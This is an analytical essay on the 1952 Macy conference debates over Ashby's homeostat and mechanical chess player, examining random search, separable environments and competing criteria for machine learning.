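On page 82, Ashby described environments that lie between two extremes, one in which everything upsets everything else and one in which the parts never affect one another. The parts of these intermediate environments are "temporarily separable, and yet by no means permanently separable". Ashby said that such environments are common.

Ashby's theory depended on this because, by his own figures, a random search takes ten times longer for each further condition it must meet at the same time. Suppose one condition takes a second to meet and twenty conditions fall into groups. The system has to meet all the conditions in a group together, but it can keep that solution while it works on the next group.

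| Grouping of the twenty conditions | Average length of the search |
|---|---|
| Twenty single conditions | 20 seconds |
| Ten pairs | 100 seconds |
| Four groups of five | About 11 hours |
| Two groups of ten | About 63 years |
| One group of twenty | 3.2 billion centuries |

Whether an animal can adapt by random trials depends mostly on the size of the largest group of linked variables in its environment. Random trials can work when the variables are linked in pairs, but not when they are linked in groups of ten. The environment must therefore be largely, though not completely, divisible into independent parts.

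Bigelow replied on page 84 that our environment does not consist of separable phenomena "in very many ways", and that Ashby's independent parts sounded right mathematically but did not exist in the real world. Malapi-Nelson suspects that Bigelow misunderstood, since Ashby had said explicitly that the parts are not permanently separable. But Bigelow could have understood this and still objected, because Ashby's argument depended on real environments separating often enough and for long enough, which is a question of fact.

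The psychologist Heinrich Klüver liked Ashby's attention to the environment but did not understand how constancies could act as barriers. Ashby explained that variables that often lock at a constant value divide a system into sub-systems that can join and separate. A variable that does not change cannot pass a change on. Suppose two rooms open onto a hall that a thermostat holds at 20 degrees. If someone opens a window in one room, the other stays warm because the hall's temperature does not change. In an occasional hard frost, the hall's heating reaches its maximum, the hall cools, and cold from the first room reaches the second, so the two rooms are then connected.

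This partly answers Bigelow's objection. The rooms are never strictly independent, since a little heat always passes between them, but small influences do no harm if each part can absorb them. The homeostat can do this, because a push that moves a needle by ten degrees does not make its uniselector step. Ashby therefore needed parts that disturb one another only slightly most of the time, which is a much more plausible assumption than the strict independence Bigelow rejected. It is still an assumption about the world, and it will fail in some cases, such as that of a hunter and its prey, which react to each other all the time.

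Gerhardt von Bonin, a neuroscientist, suggested that the animal does some of the dividing itself. He said it seems to break its environment into patterns set by its own brain so that it can deal with them. Ashby replied only that he assumed the brain works entirely for its own end. Von Bonin's suggestion would make separable environments less of a lucky accident, but it doesn't explain how the brain learned or inherited the right places to divide them. If a brain treats two connected things as separate, solving one problem will undo its solution to the other.

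### What the homeostat copies, and what the audience saw

By page 95 the discussion had turned to the machine, and Bigelow said that it "may be a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knows what". Ashby called the homeostat a machine within a machine because some of its units represent an animal and the rest represent its environment. But Bigelow had a point, because the operator decides which units are which. The operator can treat one unit as a small animal in a large environment, or three units as a large animal in a small one, and the wiring is consistent with either choice. Venturelli, in *Historia y epistemología de la cibernética temprana* (2016), reads Bigelow's questions as a complaint that Ashby had not specified what system the machine represents.

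Venturelli also suggests a defence, which is that the homeostat is an existence proof, a working example showing that a machine can behave adaptively. An existence proof does not have to resemble any particular animal. But it also doesn't show which animals, if any, adapt in this way, and Ashby went on to claim that animals do.

Wiesner then described the machine as "randomly operated", and Ashby interrupted him, saying "Just a minute. I don't like the term" (page 96). He said that the machine's behaviour depends determinately on whether its essential variables are inside or outside their limits. Ashby was right that nothing happens by chance during a run, but Wiesner's description had some basis, because the machine tries its settings in an order unrelated to their merit. The critics objected to this feature in the later exchanges, and their objection applied even though the switching was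 determinate.

On page 97 Ashby explained how the magnets and uniselectors work. He said that the needles' return to the centre after a disturbance corresponds to the behaviour of the adapted organism. He called the 45-degree limits the "lethal" state, an unfortunate word because, as he knew, an animal has to change its behaviour before it reaches a fatal value.

It is uncertain whether the homeostat was in the room. Malapi-Nelson writes as if it was, and says members of the group would not accept that four units on a table could behave like an animal, but he quotes no remark that places the machine there. Hutchinson spoke of "what we have seen here", so Ashby probably showed the group something. Shortly afterwards, however, Hutchinson mentioned the oscillation "that you first described". Ashby's explanation of the magnets could have accompanied a running machine, a film or a photograph.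 It is therefore safer to say that he described the homeostat in New York than that he demonstrated it.

### Hutchinson's ants

Hutchinson, who knew invertebrates well, asked whether Ashby thought the ordinary random searching of a lower animal was comparable to the uniselector (p. 98). Ashby said yes. Hutchinson replied that he saw nothing in the machine to clearly suggest that invertebrates behave this way, and Bigelow agreed. Hutchinson's example was an ant looking for sugar on a table.

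Ashby answered with a different comparison, suggesting that living things typically take steps to return to normal physiological conditions when something threatens their lives. Hutchinson accepted this, but said that an animal doing so does not show the machine's "fluttering oscillation". Ashby replied that some sort of random trial is necessary, and that people had described random trying in difficult situations "over and over again from Paramecium upwards".

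Hutchinson's remark about oscillation is the weaker part of his case, because a machine can be ultrastable without fluttering. The homeostat's needles swing with some settings, but in the run published in *Design for a Brain* they moved steadily outwards until the uniselector stepped. His doubt about the ant is harder to answer. Hutchinson had asked about the method, but Ashby defended the comparison by pointing to the result, a return to normal. A thermostat also returns a room to normal, without searching.

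An ant crossing a table also differs from a uniselector crossing its bank of contacts in that it tries places rather than connections. After finding the sugar, the ant may react to sugar, light and obstacles just as it did before, but when the uniselector finds a stable setting, the units react to one another in a new way. Ashby's theory concerned changes in how a system reacts, so Hutchinson's comparison, which Ashby accepted, did not fit it very well.

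### Quastler's question

Quastler said he assumed that Ashby did not regard random search as an organism's only way of reaching a normal or favourable condition. Ashby replied, "I don't know of any other way an organism can do it" (page 99).

Venturelli gives a harsher version, taken from the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, in which Quastler, Pitts and Bigelow asked sarcastically whether Ashby would go so far as to claim that random search, or Brownian motion (the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid), was the best way for an organism to find new solutions. The remark Malapi-Nelson quotes from Quastler is polite, and it is about random search as the only way, not the best way. Pitts's place among the critics is a little surprising because he ended up defending the machine, but he could have asked a hostile question and still thought the machine worth defending.

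Taken literally, Ashby's answer was wrong, and his own book contains a counterexample. When blood glucose falls, the liver releases more glucose, and the body does not try other organs first. Zoologists also knew of many animals that steer towards favourable conditions. *The Orientation of Animals* (1940), by the British zoologists Gottfried Fraenkel and Donald Gunn, had collected the evidence and separated undirected reactions from directed ones. A woodlouse's reaction to moisture is undirected. It walks about more in dry air than in moist air, so it ends up in damp places without heading for them. A fly maggot's reaction to light is directed. It makes small test movements, swinging its head from side to side as it crawls, then compares the light on the two sides and turns towards the darker one.

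Ants were a particularly bad example for Ashby, because an ant may wander at random until it finds sugar but does not find its way home at random. In 1911 the Swiss naturalist Felix Santschi shaded some homing ants from the sun and used a mirror to reflect sunlight from the opposite side. The ants turned round and walked the wrong way, because they had been steering by the sun. By 1950 the Austrian zoologist Karl von Frisch had also reported that honeybees learn the direction and distance of food from the dances of other bees.

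Ashby could have replied that the maggot and the ant already have nervous systems that work. In his terms, their feedback is stable, and random search begins only when the existing connections fail. He would then be claiming that an organism must search at random for new connections when neither its inheritance nor its past experience supplies them. This claim is much easier to defend, but it is narrower than Quastler's question, which was about finding a favourable condition and so covered everything the maggot does.

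Another defence of random search appeals to evolution. Venturelli notes that *Design for a Brain* treats the brain throughout as an organ that developed through natural selection, and natural selection works on variations that arise without regard to their usefulness. On this view, the maggot's steering also results from blind trials by its ancestors. This is a good point, but it is about the species rather than the organism, and each maggot still finds the dark without searching at random.

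Ashby's appeal to *Paramecium* was much stronger. He had read the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings, whose *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906) was the standard account of trial and error in simple animals. *Paramecium* is single-celled and swims by beating the fine hairs on its surface. When it meets an obstacle or a harmful chemical, it backs away, turns, and swims forward again, repeating this until it gets clear. Jennings found that it always turns towards the same side of its body, wherever the obstacle is. Because it also rolls as it swims, it sets off in a more or less arbitrary direction.

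Jennings also put a drop of weak acid, which these animals favour, into the water. They swam into the drop by chance, and when they reached its edge on the way out, they backed and turned, so more and more collected inside. Ashby's description of trial and error in his 1945 paper fits this closely. The trials begin when conditions become hostile, the next trial is not necessarily better than the last, and the trials stop when one works. As with the ant, though, each trial changes the animal's direction but not its way of reacting.

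*Stentor*, another single-celled animal Jennings studied, lives attached by one end inside a tube and does change its way of reacting. When Jennings dropped grains of red dye on one, it first bent to the side. As the grains kept coming, it reversed the beat of its hairs, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. This was trial and error, as Ashby said, but *Stentor* began with the least disruptive responses and left its tube only after the others had failed.

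## Whether settling into stability is learning

Bigelow also doubted that a machine has learned anything when its search ends in a stable setting. This doubt would have remained even if every animal searched as the homeostat does. The argument about it is on pages 103 to 106 of the Transactions.

### Bigelow's question

Bigelow asked how the homeostat's random discovery of an equilibrium was comparable to learning. Venturelli takes the question from a 2008 book by John Johnston, who considered it the group's main criticism of the machine. Venturelli describes the wider unease about randomness similarly, saying that learning and problem-solving have a structure and that a search with none seems a poor explanation of them.

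Ashby answered, "I don't think it matters." He probably meant that people could use the word "learning" as they liked, provided they agreed on what the machine did. But learning is central to *Design for a Brain*. In the first chapter, Ashby sets aside inborn reflexes to concentrate on learned behaviour. The problem he poses is what changes in the brain when an animal learns, and why its behaviour usually changes for the better. If the homeostat does not learn, it does not illustrate a solution to that problem.

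Ashby then appealed to learning "in the objective sense". His rule was to use a psychological concept only if he could show it in objective form in a non-living system, and then to mean only that form. A cyberneticist could hardly object to this, since Bigelow himself had helped to define purpose by outward behaviour in 1943. But the rule left open which outward facts amount to learning, so the group still had to choose them.

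### Young's condition

Young, who trained octopuses, said that learning requires a system's properties to change, and he did not think the homeostat's properties had changed. Ashby replied that the machine behaves differently after it settles into stability.

Young distinguished a change of state from a change in how a thing reacts. A marble pushed up the side of a bowl changes position, but it will roll back from the next push exactly as it did from the last. An octopus shocked while attacking a crab beside a white plate later leaves such crabs alone, though it still attacks crabs without the plate. Young and his colleague Brian Boycott had trained octopuses this way and found that removing the brain's vertical lobe destroyed the habit. The animals could then relearn it only if the trials followed within minutes of each other. Young therefore had reason to think of learning as a lasting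 change that an experimenter can look for in a specific place.

By this standard Ashby had the stronger argument. If an operator pushes a needle before the search, it runs out to its limit, but if he pushes it the same way afterwards, it returns to the centre. The change also has a definite location in the uniselector, which has moved to another contact. Young would be right only if he counted the uniselectors and their wiring list as part of one machine whose laws never change. But an octopus, counted together with its whole brain, also obeys fixed laws, so by that reasoning nothing would learn.

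Ashby's reply was still too weak to settle the matter, since many things that don't learn also behave differently after something has happened to them, as a cup does after someone drops it.

### The ball bearing in the box

As a counterexample, Bigelow imagined a box with a hole in it and a ball bearing inside. If someone bangs the box for long enough, the ball falls out. The box has then reached an equilibrium by random trials, and it behaves differently because it no longer rattles, but nobody would say it has learned to get rid of the ball.

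The number of trials can follow the same pattern in the box and the homeostat. If each bang has a one in ten chance of sending the ball through the hole, the box needs ten bangs on average, and about one time in eight it needs more than twenty. The same figures hold for a homeostat when one setting in ten is stable. An observer who knew only how many trials each search took could not tell which machine had produced the results. So if the homeostat learns and the box does not, the evidence must come from something other than the course of the search.

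Pitts replied that the homeostat is "a bit better than that". He therefore sided with Ashby on the question of learning, although Dupuy counts him among the sarcastic critics of random search.

The box and the homeostat differ in what starts and stops their trials. A person bangs the box, and can keep banging it after the ball has gone. The homeostat starts searching when it fails, stops when it succeeds, and starts again if it fails again. Principia Cybernetica Web defines the homeostat by this behaviour. The box can't start again once it has lost its ball, just as the weighted piece of elastic in Ashby's 1945 paper could break only once.

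However, Bigelow could have repaired his example. Suppose the ball's weight closes a switch that runs a motor, and the motor shakes the box. The ball now starts the shaking and stops it by falling out. If a chute also puts the ball back whenever someone tilts the table, the box will begin another search after each new failure. The modified box does everything that made the homeostat better than the original box, but most people would still hesitate to say that it learns.

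The box's search ends with a ball on the floor, which has no further effect. The homeostat's search ends with a set of connections that determine how the needles will respond to later pushes, including pushes of sizes and directions that did not occur during the search. This seems to me the best defence of Pitts's remark, although the Transactions do not attribute it to him.

### Shannon's mouse

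McCulloch answered Bigelow with the example of a machine the group already knew. In March 1951, at the eighth conference, the mathematician Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories had shown them a device that finds its way through a maze. People usually call it Shannon's mouse, but 杉本 (Sugimoto, 2010), in *クロード・シャノンの迷路探索機* ("Claude Shannon's Maze-Solving Machines"), points out that Shannon built two such devices. The famous one, pictured in *Life* magazine, moved a small mouse. The earlier one moved a metal finger, and Shannon described it in his only published paper on the subject, his presentation to the Macy group.

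The maze was a five-by-five grid of squares with partitions that Shannon could rearrange. Two motors moved the finger. At the centre of each square, the machine chose a direction. If the finger hit a partition, the motors brought it back to the centre and the machine tried another direction. For each square, relays stored the direction in which the finger had last left. When the finger touched the goal, a bell rang and the motors stopped. Shannon then put the finger back at the start, and it reached the goal without touching a partition or entering a blind alley. It could do the same from any square it had visited.

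McCulloch argued that the homeostat learns the way Shannon's mouse learns one maze. Bigelow had no doubt that the mouse could learn. His "Surely" in this part of the transcript refers to the mouse, though it is easy to mistake for a concession to Ashby.

The comparison works well for what happens after a search. On the mouse's second run, the finger reaches the goal without further exploration. Similarly, when a needle of the homeostat is pushed a second time, it returns to the centre without another step of the uniselector. Each machine succeeds the second time because of something it kept from the first. Anyone who says the mouse learns in this way needs a reason to deny that the homeostat learns too.

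Bigelow could have given such a reason, because the two machines search differently. When Pitts asked in 1951 whether the mouse chose its directions at random, Shannon said it followed a fixed strategy. More importantly, each collision rules out one exit from one square, while the homeostat's relay does not indicate which connection is at fault. Suppose a route passes through ten squares, each with three possible exits, two of them blocked by partitions. A machine that tries the exits one at a time needs two tries per square on average, or twenty in all. A machine that had to guess the whole route at once, and found out only at the end whether it was right, would need 3¹⁰, or 59,049, guesses on average. Real mazes have blind alleys, so the mouse does less well than this, but it still solves its problem in parts.

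McCulloch's argument therefore answers an objection to calling the equilibrium learning, but not an objection to the random search that found it. Bigelow's question had mentioned both. Ashby was thinking about maze-solving machines at the time. The index to his 1952 journal, reproduced on ashby.info, points to an entry on them on the page before his itinerary for the American trip, which includes Bell Laboratories and Shannon.

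### Three criteria

The speakers used "learning" to mean several things, and much of their disagreement disappears once these meanings are distinguished. A system shows changed behaviour if it responds differently to the same situation after some experience. It shows retention of what worked if it keeps a successful way of responding and gives up unsuccessful ones. It shows faster relearning if, after dealing with a different problem, it masters the original one again in less time than it first took.

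Young asked for changed behaviour, whereas McCulloch's comparison concerns retention. Psychologists have long measured retention by how much faster something is relearned. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published his results in 1885, learned lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and learned them again. Relearning took 58 per cent less time after about twenty minutes and 21 per cent less after a month, even when he could recall little of the list.

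| | Changed behaviour | Retention of what worked | Faster relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigelow's box | Yes: it no longer rattles | No: the ball stays out whether or not this is an improvement | No: once someone puts the ball back, the banging takes as long as before |
| Shannon's mouse | Yes: the finger goes straight to the goal | Yes, square by square | No, except for directions in squares that a later search happens to miss |
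| Homeostat | Yes: the needle returns instead of running out | Yes, while the setting keeps the needles within their limits | No, unless the later setting happens to suit the first problem too |

The mouse's failure on the last criterion came up in 1951, when Shannon moved some partitions so that the old solution led the finger round in a circle. After a set number of moves, a counter returned the machine to exploring. Teuber asked whether it had to learn the whole maze again or could still use part of what it had learned. Shannon said it could not use its earlier information, which fits McCulloch's phrase "one maze".

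*Design for a Brain* sets a slightly stricter standard for learning than the answer Ashby gave Young. Ashby writes that when animals and children learn, their behaviour "changes usually for the better". A burned child avoids the fire, and people would think a child abnormal who used the experience to reach the flames more quickly. The box fails this standard because losing a ball doesn't protect any essential variable. The homeostat meets it because its needles do better after the search than before. Ashby's position on page 103 would have been stronger if he had used this standard.

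### Returning to the first environment

The homeostat has trouble relearning because of how it is built. Suppose one uniselector faces environment A, then environment B, then A again. Of its 25 positions, only position 7 is stable in A and only position 12 is stable in B.

1. The uniselector starts at position 1 in environment A. It takes six steps to reach position 7 and stops.
2. Environment B replaces A. Position 7 is now unstable, so the uniselector takes five steps to position 12 and stops.
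3. Environment A returns. The uniselector can only move forward, so it goes through positions 13 to 25, starts again at 1, and reaches position 7 after twenty steps.

The machine needed six steps to find the setting for A the first time and twenty the second. A uniselector starting from a random position, with no experience of A, would need twelve on average. The machine did worse because it had already moved past the setting for A and would reach it again only near the end of a full turn. If B now returns, the search takes five steps, as before, and the counts of twenty and five repeat for as long as the environments alternate.

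The machine does better in the general case, but it still gains nothing from experience. Assume that each setting has a chance p of being stable in A, whether or not it is stable in B. When A returns, the machine has the setting it selected for B, which has a chance p of being stable in A as well. If it is not, the machine must search again, which takes 1/p trials on average, as it did the first time. If p is one in ten, both searches take an average of ten trials. The old setting is still on the wiring list, but nothing in the machine marks it as one that worked.

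One of Ashby's own examples of human learning passes this test. A student using a compound microscope who sees the object off to the right has to push the slide farther right to centre it, because the microscope reverses the usual relation between movement and sight. The student is clumsy at first, but the movements become accurate after a few days. This reversal closely resembles an experimenter's reversal of a connection on the homeostat. But the student can still pick up a pencil after looking up from the microscope, whereas the homeostat, once it has adapted, no longer has the setting that worked before the reversal.

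Ashby knew that the homeostat could lose old adaptations as it acquired new ones. He looked for ways to prevent this in the later chapters of his book and in his work after 1952, but the dispute at the Macy conference was about the machine he had built.

### Training by punishment

*Design for a Brain* reports an experiment in which Ashby trained the homeostat, using three connected units, much as a trainer teaches an animal a trick. From time to time he pushed the needle of unit 1 down and watched unit 2. If unit 2 also moved down, he punished the machine by forcing the needle of unit 3 past its limit, which made the machine change its connections, and then he tested it again. Eventually the machine reached a setting with which unit 2 moved up when he pushed unit 1 down, and he no longer needed to punish it.

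Ashby compared this with an experiment by the American psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer, who put a rat in a box with an electrified floor and a pedal that switched off the shock. The rat jumped, ran about, squealed and bit the bars until it happened to press the pedal. After about ten trials, it usually went straight to the pedal when the shock began.

The trained homeostat meets the criterion of changed behaviour, because the same push on unit 1 now has the opposite effect on unit 2. It also retains what worked, because the new response lasts as long as the trainer is satisfied. But a downward movement of unit 2 does not endanger the machine, and it counts as a failure only because Ashby, as the trainer, made it one. He would have replied that the same holds for circus animals, whose trainers also decide which movements to punish.

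The experiment does not test faster relearning. To test it, Ashby would have had to reward the opposite response for a while and then return to the original rule. If half of the settings the machine can reach give the response he wants, each retraining takes two trials on average, whether it is the second or the twentieth. Mowrer's rats did better in a comparable test published in 1940. Some had found that they could reduce the shock by sitting up on their hind legs, and had later switched to pressing the pedal. When Mowrer made the pedal itself give a shock, most of these rats soon went back to sitting up, while rats that had learned only the pedal kept pressing it.

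Learning from punishment is also only part of what psychologists meant by learning. The homeostat's uniselectors do not move while its needles are within their limits, so it acquires nothing from a run in which they stay there. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let hungry rats wander through a maze for ten days without food at the end. The rats improved little, but once food appeared they soon made as few errors as rats that had found food there every day. They had evidently learned something about the maze before any success reinforced it.

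### Alternating environments

In the other experiment, Ashby kept reversing a commutator until the uniselectors no longer stepped. This is closer to the case of A, then B, then A again.

The machine had found one setting that made it unnecessary to switch between two ways of behaving, so it had not learned to switch. Judged by a count of trials, this still looks like a perfect case of faster relearning, because the machine needed several steps to adapt at first and none later.

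Under the same assumptions, with p at one in ten, the machine needs a hundred trials on average to find a setting that suits both environments. Each search takes ten trials on average and ends at a setting that suits the current environment. One such setting in ten also suits the other, so the machine goes through ten searches on average. The later searches are no shorter than the earlier ones. The number of trials after each reversal would fluctuate around ten and then drop to zero at once, whereas a gradual decline would show that the machine was profiting from its earlier searches.

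There may also be no setting that works in both environments. If food is on the left in one and on the right in the other, no fixed habit of turning will find it in both. In 1954 the psychologists Dufort, Guttman and Kimble reported that rats which had to reverse their choice repeatedly made fewer and fewer errors before switching, until a single error was enough. At the first Macy conference, Bateson had called something similar "learning to learn". A homeostat with no setting for both environments would get no better at searching from one switch to the next.

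An experimenter can tell the two kinds of success apart without opening the machine by alternating between environments that require opposite responses and counting the trials. The homeostat would pass Young's test and McCulloch's comparison but fail this test.

### Ecological systems

Bateson extended the argument from machines to ecological systems, and Hutchinson, an ecologist, took up the comparison. If a system learns whenever it changes until it becomes stable, then a lake could learn, not just an animal or a machine with a brain-like part. The species in a lake affect one another as the homeostat's needles do. When a new fish arrives or the water warms, some populations grow or collapse, and some species disappear while others come in, until a combination of species persists.

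Hutchinson had doubted that an ant searches like a uniselector, but he could consistently accept this comparison because it does not depend on how individual animals behave. Others might take it as an argument against Ashby, since a definition of learning that includes lakes may be too broad. Bateson did not see it that way, and in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* he later wrote that Lake Erie was part of a larger mental system and that people could drive the lake insane.

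Ashby's mathematics applies to ecology. Asaro lists a 1970 paper by Ashby and M. R. Gardner on how the stability of large systems depends on the number of connections between their variables, and in 1972 the ecologist Robert May used a related result to argue that complexity alone does not make an ecosystem stable. But sharing a theory of stability with the homeostat does not show that an ecosystem learns.

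The three criteria give a more definite answer, which varies from lake to lake. A lake that has lost a species responds differently to the next warm summer, so its behaviour has changed. The surviving combination of species lasts because combinations that could not last have gone, and the homeostat's retention is of much the same kind. Faster relearning depends on what remains of the earlier community. If a species has died out everywhere, the lake is like Bigelow's box after the ball has fallen through the hole. But many water fleas leave resting eggs in the mud, some of which can hatch decades later. When the old conditions return, a lake with such eggs may recover its former community faster than it first acquired it, and in this respect it would do better than the homeostat.

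## The mechanical chess player and the value of randomness

Ashby's second talk, "Mechanical Chess Player", runs from page 151 to page 154 of the Transactions. Bigelow's objection to random search in response to this talk was more exact than his objection to the homeostat. The participants argued about whether randomness gives a machine anything it could not get more efficiently in another way, without having to decide whether a chess machine resembles an animal.

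### Outplaying the designer

Ashby asked whether a chess machine can outplay its designer, which is harder than beating him. In a 1950 article, now online as Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning*, Shannon had already written that a machine might well defeat the person who programmed it. Shannon's machine would win because it calculates quickly and does not get tired. Ashby excluded such wins by letting the machine look no further ahead than its designer. If the designer can foresee only three moves, the machine is limited to three as well, and it has to win by judging the resulting positions better.

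He proposed a machine that would find its own ways of judging:

1. A random source, such as Brownian movement, supplies transformations, which are rules for turning the position on the board into something else, such as a pattern or a number.
2. The machine attaches values to the results and prefers moves that lead to high values.
3. If it wins the game, it retains the transformations and valuations it used. If it loses, it breaks them up and forms new ones.

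One transformation might happen to count the squares to which the machine's pieces can move, and another might count its pieces on black squares. The first count is a crude measure of mobility, which strong players value, while the second is nearly worthless. The machine has to play some games before it can distinguish between them, and the designer need not have thought of either.

Taken literally, the third step would work badly, because even a good valuation loses some games. Suppose a good valuation wins 60 per cent of games against a certain opponent and a useless one wins 50 per cent, with no draws. If the machine breaks up a valuation after its first defeat, a good one lasts 2.5 games on average and a useless one lasts 2. If one new valuation in ten is good, the machine will use a good one in about 12 per cent of its games, hardly more than the 10 per cent expected if it ignored the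 results. If it tried each valuation for a hundred games and kept those with at least 55 wins, it would keep nearly nine in ten of the good ones and fewer than one in five of the useless ones. This fixes the scheme but makes it about fifty times slower. Ashby (1951) had noted a related danger before the conference, writing in *Volume 15 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* that eliminating wrong moves at chess "may eliminate too much".

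### "One iota of information"

Bigelow objected that Brownian movement does not add "one iota of information". He was talking about information that helps someone play chess, and in that sense he was right, because knowing how ten coins fell does not help a player decide whether to move the rook. His claim is false by Shannon's measure, under which ten coin tosses contain ten bits because it takes ten yes-or-no answers to report them. By that measure, a noisy source produces bits without end.

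The information in Ashby's scheme comes from the results of the games. A game without draws has two possible outcomes, so its result supplies at most one bit. Singling out one valuation among 1,024 takes ten bits, and therefore at least ten games, even if every result is reliable. Ten games would be enough only if each one could rule out half of the remaining candidates. A machine that tests one valuation at a time needs hundreds. The online essay *Worse Than Random* similarly argues that pure chance needs 4,096 tries to achieve twelve bits of improvement, and that the improvement comes from the selection.

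Ashby did not really disagree. Another journal summary from before his American trip, "Cleverness, by Selection out of Thermal Noise", already credits selection as well as randomness. He developed the idea in a later paper, *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956), on machines that could solve problems beyond their designers. There he codes a familiar trigonometric equation of thirteen symbols as 73 binary digits. If each turn of a colliding air molecule to the left or right counts as a digit, the equation occurs more than a hundred thousand times a second in one cubic centimetre of air. A child can also doodle it by accident, but will doodle false equations just as readily. Once the child has learned some mathematics, he produces fewer equations and more of them are true. On Ashby's account, ideas are plentiful and a genius is someone who discards the bad ones.

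### Whether strategy differs from analysis

Bigelow also attacked the way Ashby had set up the question. He said that analysis and strategy are the same thing, so a limit on one limits the other. If he was right, a machine that can see only three moves ahead cannot have a deeper strategy than a designer who sees three moves ahead.

In theory, chess can be analyzed completely, because it is finite and hides nothing from either player. That analysis would show every position to be a win, a draw or a loss. When a player calls a position strong, he is estimating what the analysis would find. A player who could calculate to the end of the game would not need strategy.

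Ashby answered by pointing to the kind of advice that a master like José Raúl Capablanca, the Cuban world chess champion from 1921 to 1927, can give. Capablanca's textbook *Chess Fundamentals*, for instance, tells beginners to bring out their pieces quickly and control the centre. A beginner who follows this advice plays better without seeing any further ahead. Bigelow replied that such advice is a statistic of experience. Hutchinson then restated Ashby's position, and Ashby agreed with his version.

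Bigelow's reply was correct, but it helped Ashby's case. If the advice sums up what happened in many earlier games, it contains information that a player cannot get by looking three moves ahead in the present one. Because experience accumulates between games, a machine and its designer can calculate equally far ahead in each game and still differ in skill. The reply also supports Bigelow's first objection, since a statistic of experience does not come from Brownian movement.

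Ashby may have underrated analysis. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* he imagined a board with ten white and ten black men, each able to move to six squares, and asked how long it would take to examine the next two moves on each side. He calculated that a machine testing a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years. His figure corresponds to about 6⁴⁰ possibilities, which assumes that all ten men on a side move at once. In chess only one man moves at a time, so each turn offers about sixty choices and four turns offer 60⁴, or about thirteen million. The machine would examine them in thirteen seconds. Chess is still far too large to analyse to the end, but looking a few moves ahead takes far less computation than Ashby supposed.

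Ashby had discussed at more length whether a machine could outplay its designer in a 1952 paper, "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?", which Asaro lists in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. Roger Conant, who edited a collection of Ashby's papers, summarizes it in his introduction to the reprint of the 1956 paper. Ashby connected chess with the argument from design, an old argument for the existence of God that takes it as self-evident that a machine cannot show more design than its maker put into it. Ashby replied that it can, if the maker arranges for it to use information from its own experience. The true designer is then the maker together with the environment. In this argument, experience has the role that Bigelow had denied to noise. The argument does not address whether a machine that plays better than its maker has goals of its own, because the maker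 still decides that winning counts as success.

### Thirteen trials or twenty-five

Even if a machine gets all its information from results, the order in which it tries things matters. Wiesner compared random search with shuffling through cards. Suppose a player wants the ace of spades from a pack of 52. If he turns the cards over one by one, he turns over 26.5 on average, since the ace is equally likely to be in any place. If he draws a card, puts it back and shuffles before drawing again, he needs 52 draws on average, because he may redraw cards he has already rejected.

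With one good option among N, a search without repetition takes (N + 1)/2 trials on average and a random search with repetition takes N. For the 25 positions of a uniselector, the averages are 13 and 25 trials. Randomness makes the search slower, as Savage had told MacKay a year earlier.

Malapi-Nelson quotes a journal note in which Ashby wrote that Bigelow had been "very insistent" and had seen "no virtue in random searching as against systematic searching". Malapi-Nelson connects the note with the talk on the homeostat, but it fits the chess discussion at least as well.

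The objection only partly applies to the homeostat, however. Ashby randomized the values once, when he wired the machine, and the uniselector then stepped through them in a fixed order. A single unit working alone therefore searches systematically and needs 13 trials on average, not 25.

The advantage of going in order is also less certain when several options are good. Black notes in *random search*, an entry in an online dictionary of algorithms, that a random search is then faster on average than a search through a list, but this is true only of some lists. Suppose five of a uniselector's 25 positions are good and it starts at a random position, which counts as its first trial.

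| Where the five good positions are | Average trials, stepping in order | Average trials, drawing at random with repetition |
|---|---|---|
| All next to one another | 9.4 | 5 |
| Scattered at random | 4.3 | 5 |
| Evenly spaced | 3 | 5 |

Stepping through the positions in order works badly when the good ones are bunched together, because the uniselector may have to cross a long run of bad ones. A searcher who knows nothing about the list can guard against this by shuffling it once and trying each position in turn without repetition, which takes 4.3 trials on average whatever the original order. Randomness is useful here, and this is compatible with Bigelow's arithmetic.

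The difference between the two methods also shrinks when the list is very long. In the pages that follow the note on Bigelow, Ashby wrote that a supposedly systematic search over more than 10¹⁵ possibilities is random for the portion searched. At a million trials a second, 10¹⁵ trials take about 32 years, so most searches of this size stop early. Suppose one possibility is good, the order of the list is unrelated to merit, and the search stops after a thousandth of the total. A systematic search has a 0.1 per cent chance of having found the good possibility, and a random one has almost the same chance, 0.09995 per cent, because it has repeated very few trials.

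Avoiding repetition also requires a record of what the machine has already tried. A uniselector's current position is that record. A machine that forms valuations from noise would have to store every valuation it had rejected, or it would sometimes test one again.

### Noise in the two machines

Bateson remarked that noise has a different place in the chess machine than in the homeostat. The homeostat's only randomness is in its fixed wiring list, where each value is itself a connection. In the chess machine, the random source works while the machine is in use and produces a way of judging positions, so noise affects the moves only indirectly. A player that picked its moves at random would be closer to the homeostat, but it would play very badly.

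The difference matters for the comparison with the designer. Ashby supplied every value in the homeostat, so a critic could say that the machine only picks from what he gave it. Ashby also had doubts about how much it achieved. In a January 1952 entry reproduced on ashby.info, he noted that the homeostat's amplification factor was less than one, which seems to mean that he had put more selection into its design than the machine carried out. In his 1956 paper, he answers the critic by connecting the machine to a noisy vacuum tube, which supplies an endless variety of trials that the designer has neither chosen nor seen, until one succeeds.

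### Whether counting would do as well

Noise can thus supply candidates that the designer did not list, but so can a counter. Suppose twenty binary digits describe a valuation, giving 1,048,576 possible valuations. A counter that runs from twenty zeros to twenty ones produces each of them once, and the designer need not have considered any of them individually. The designer chooses the code, which limits both methods equally. If no combination of twenty digits expresses the idea that a rook is stronger on an open file, neither the counter nor the noise can produce it.

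Bigelow was therefore right that noise has no special power to create good ideas, and Ashby was right that a machine can find good ideas its designer never had. Noise may still be the more convenient source, since it requires no record and no decision about where to start. Some games require it, such as matching pennies, where an opponent who can predict a player's choice will exploit it. Chess players see the whole board, so a perfect player would not need to be unpredictable.

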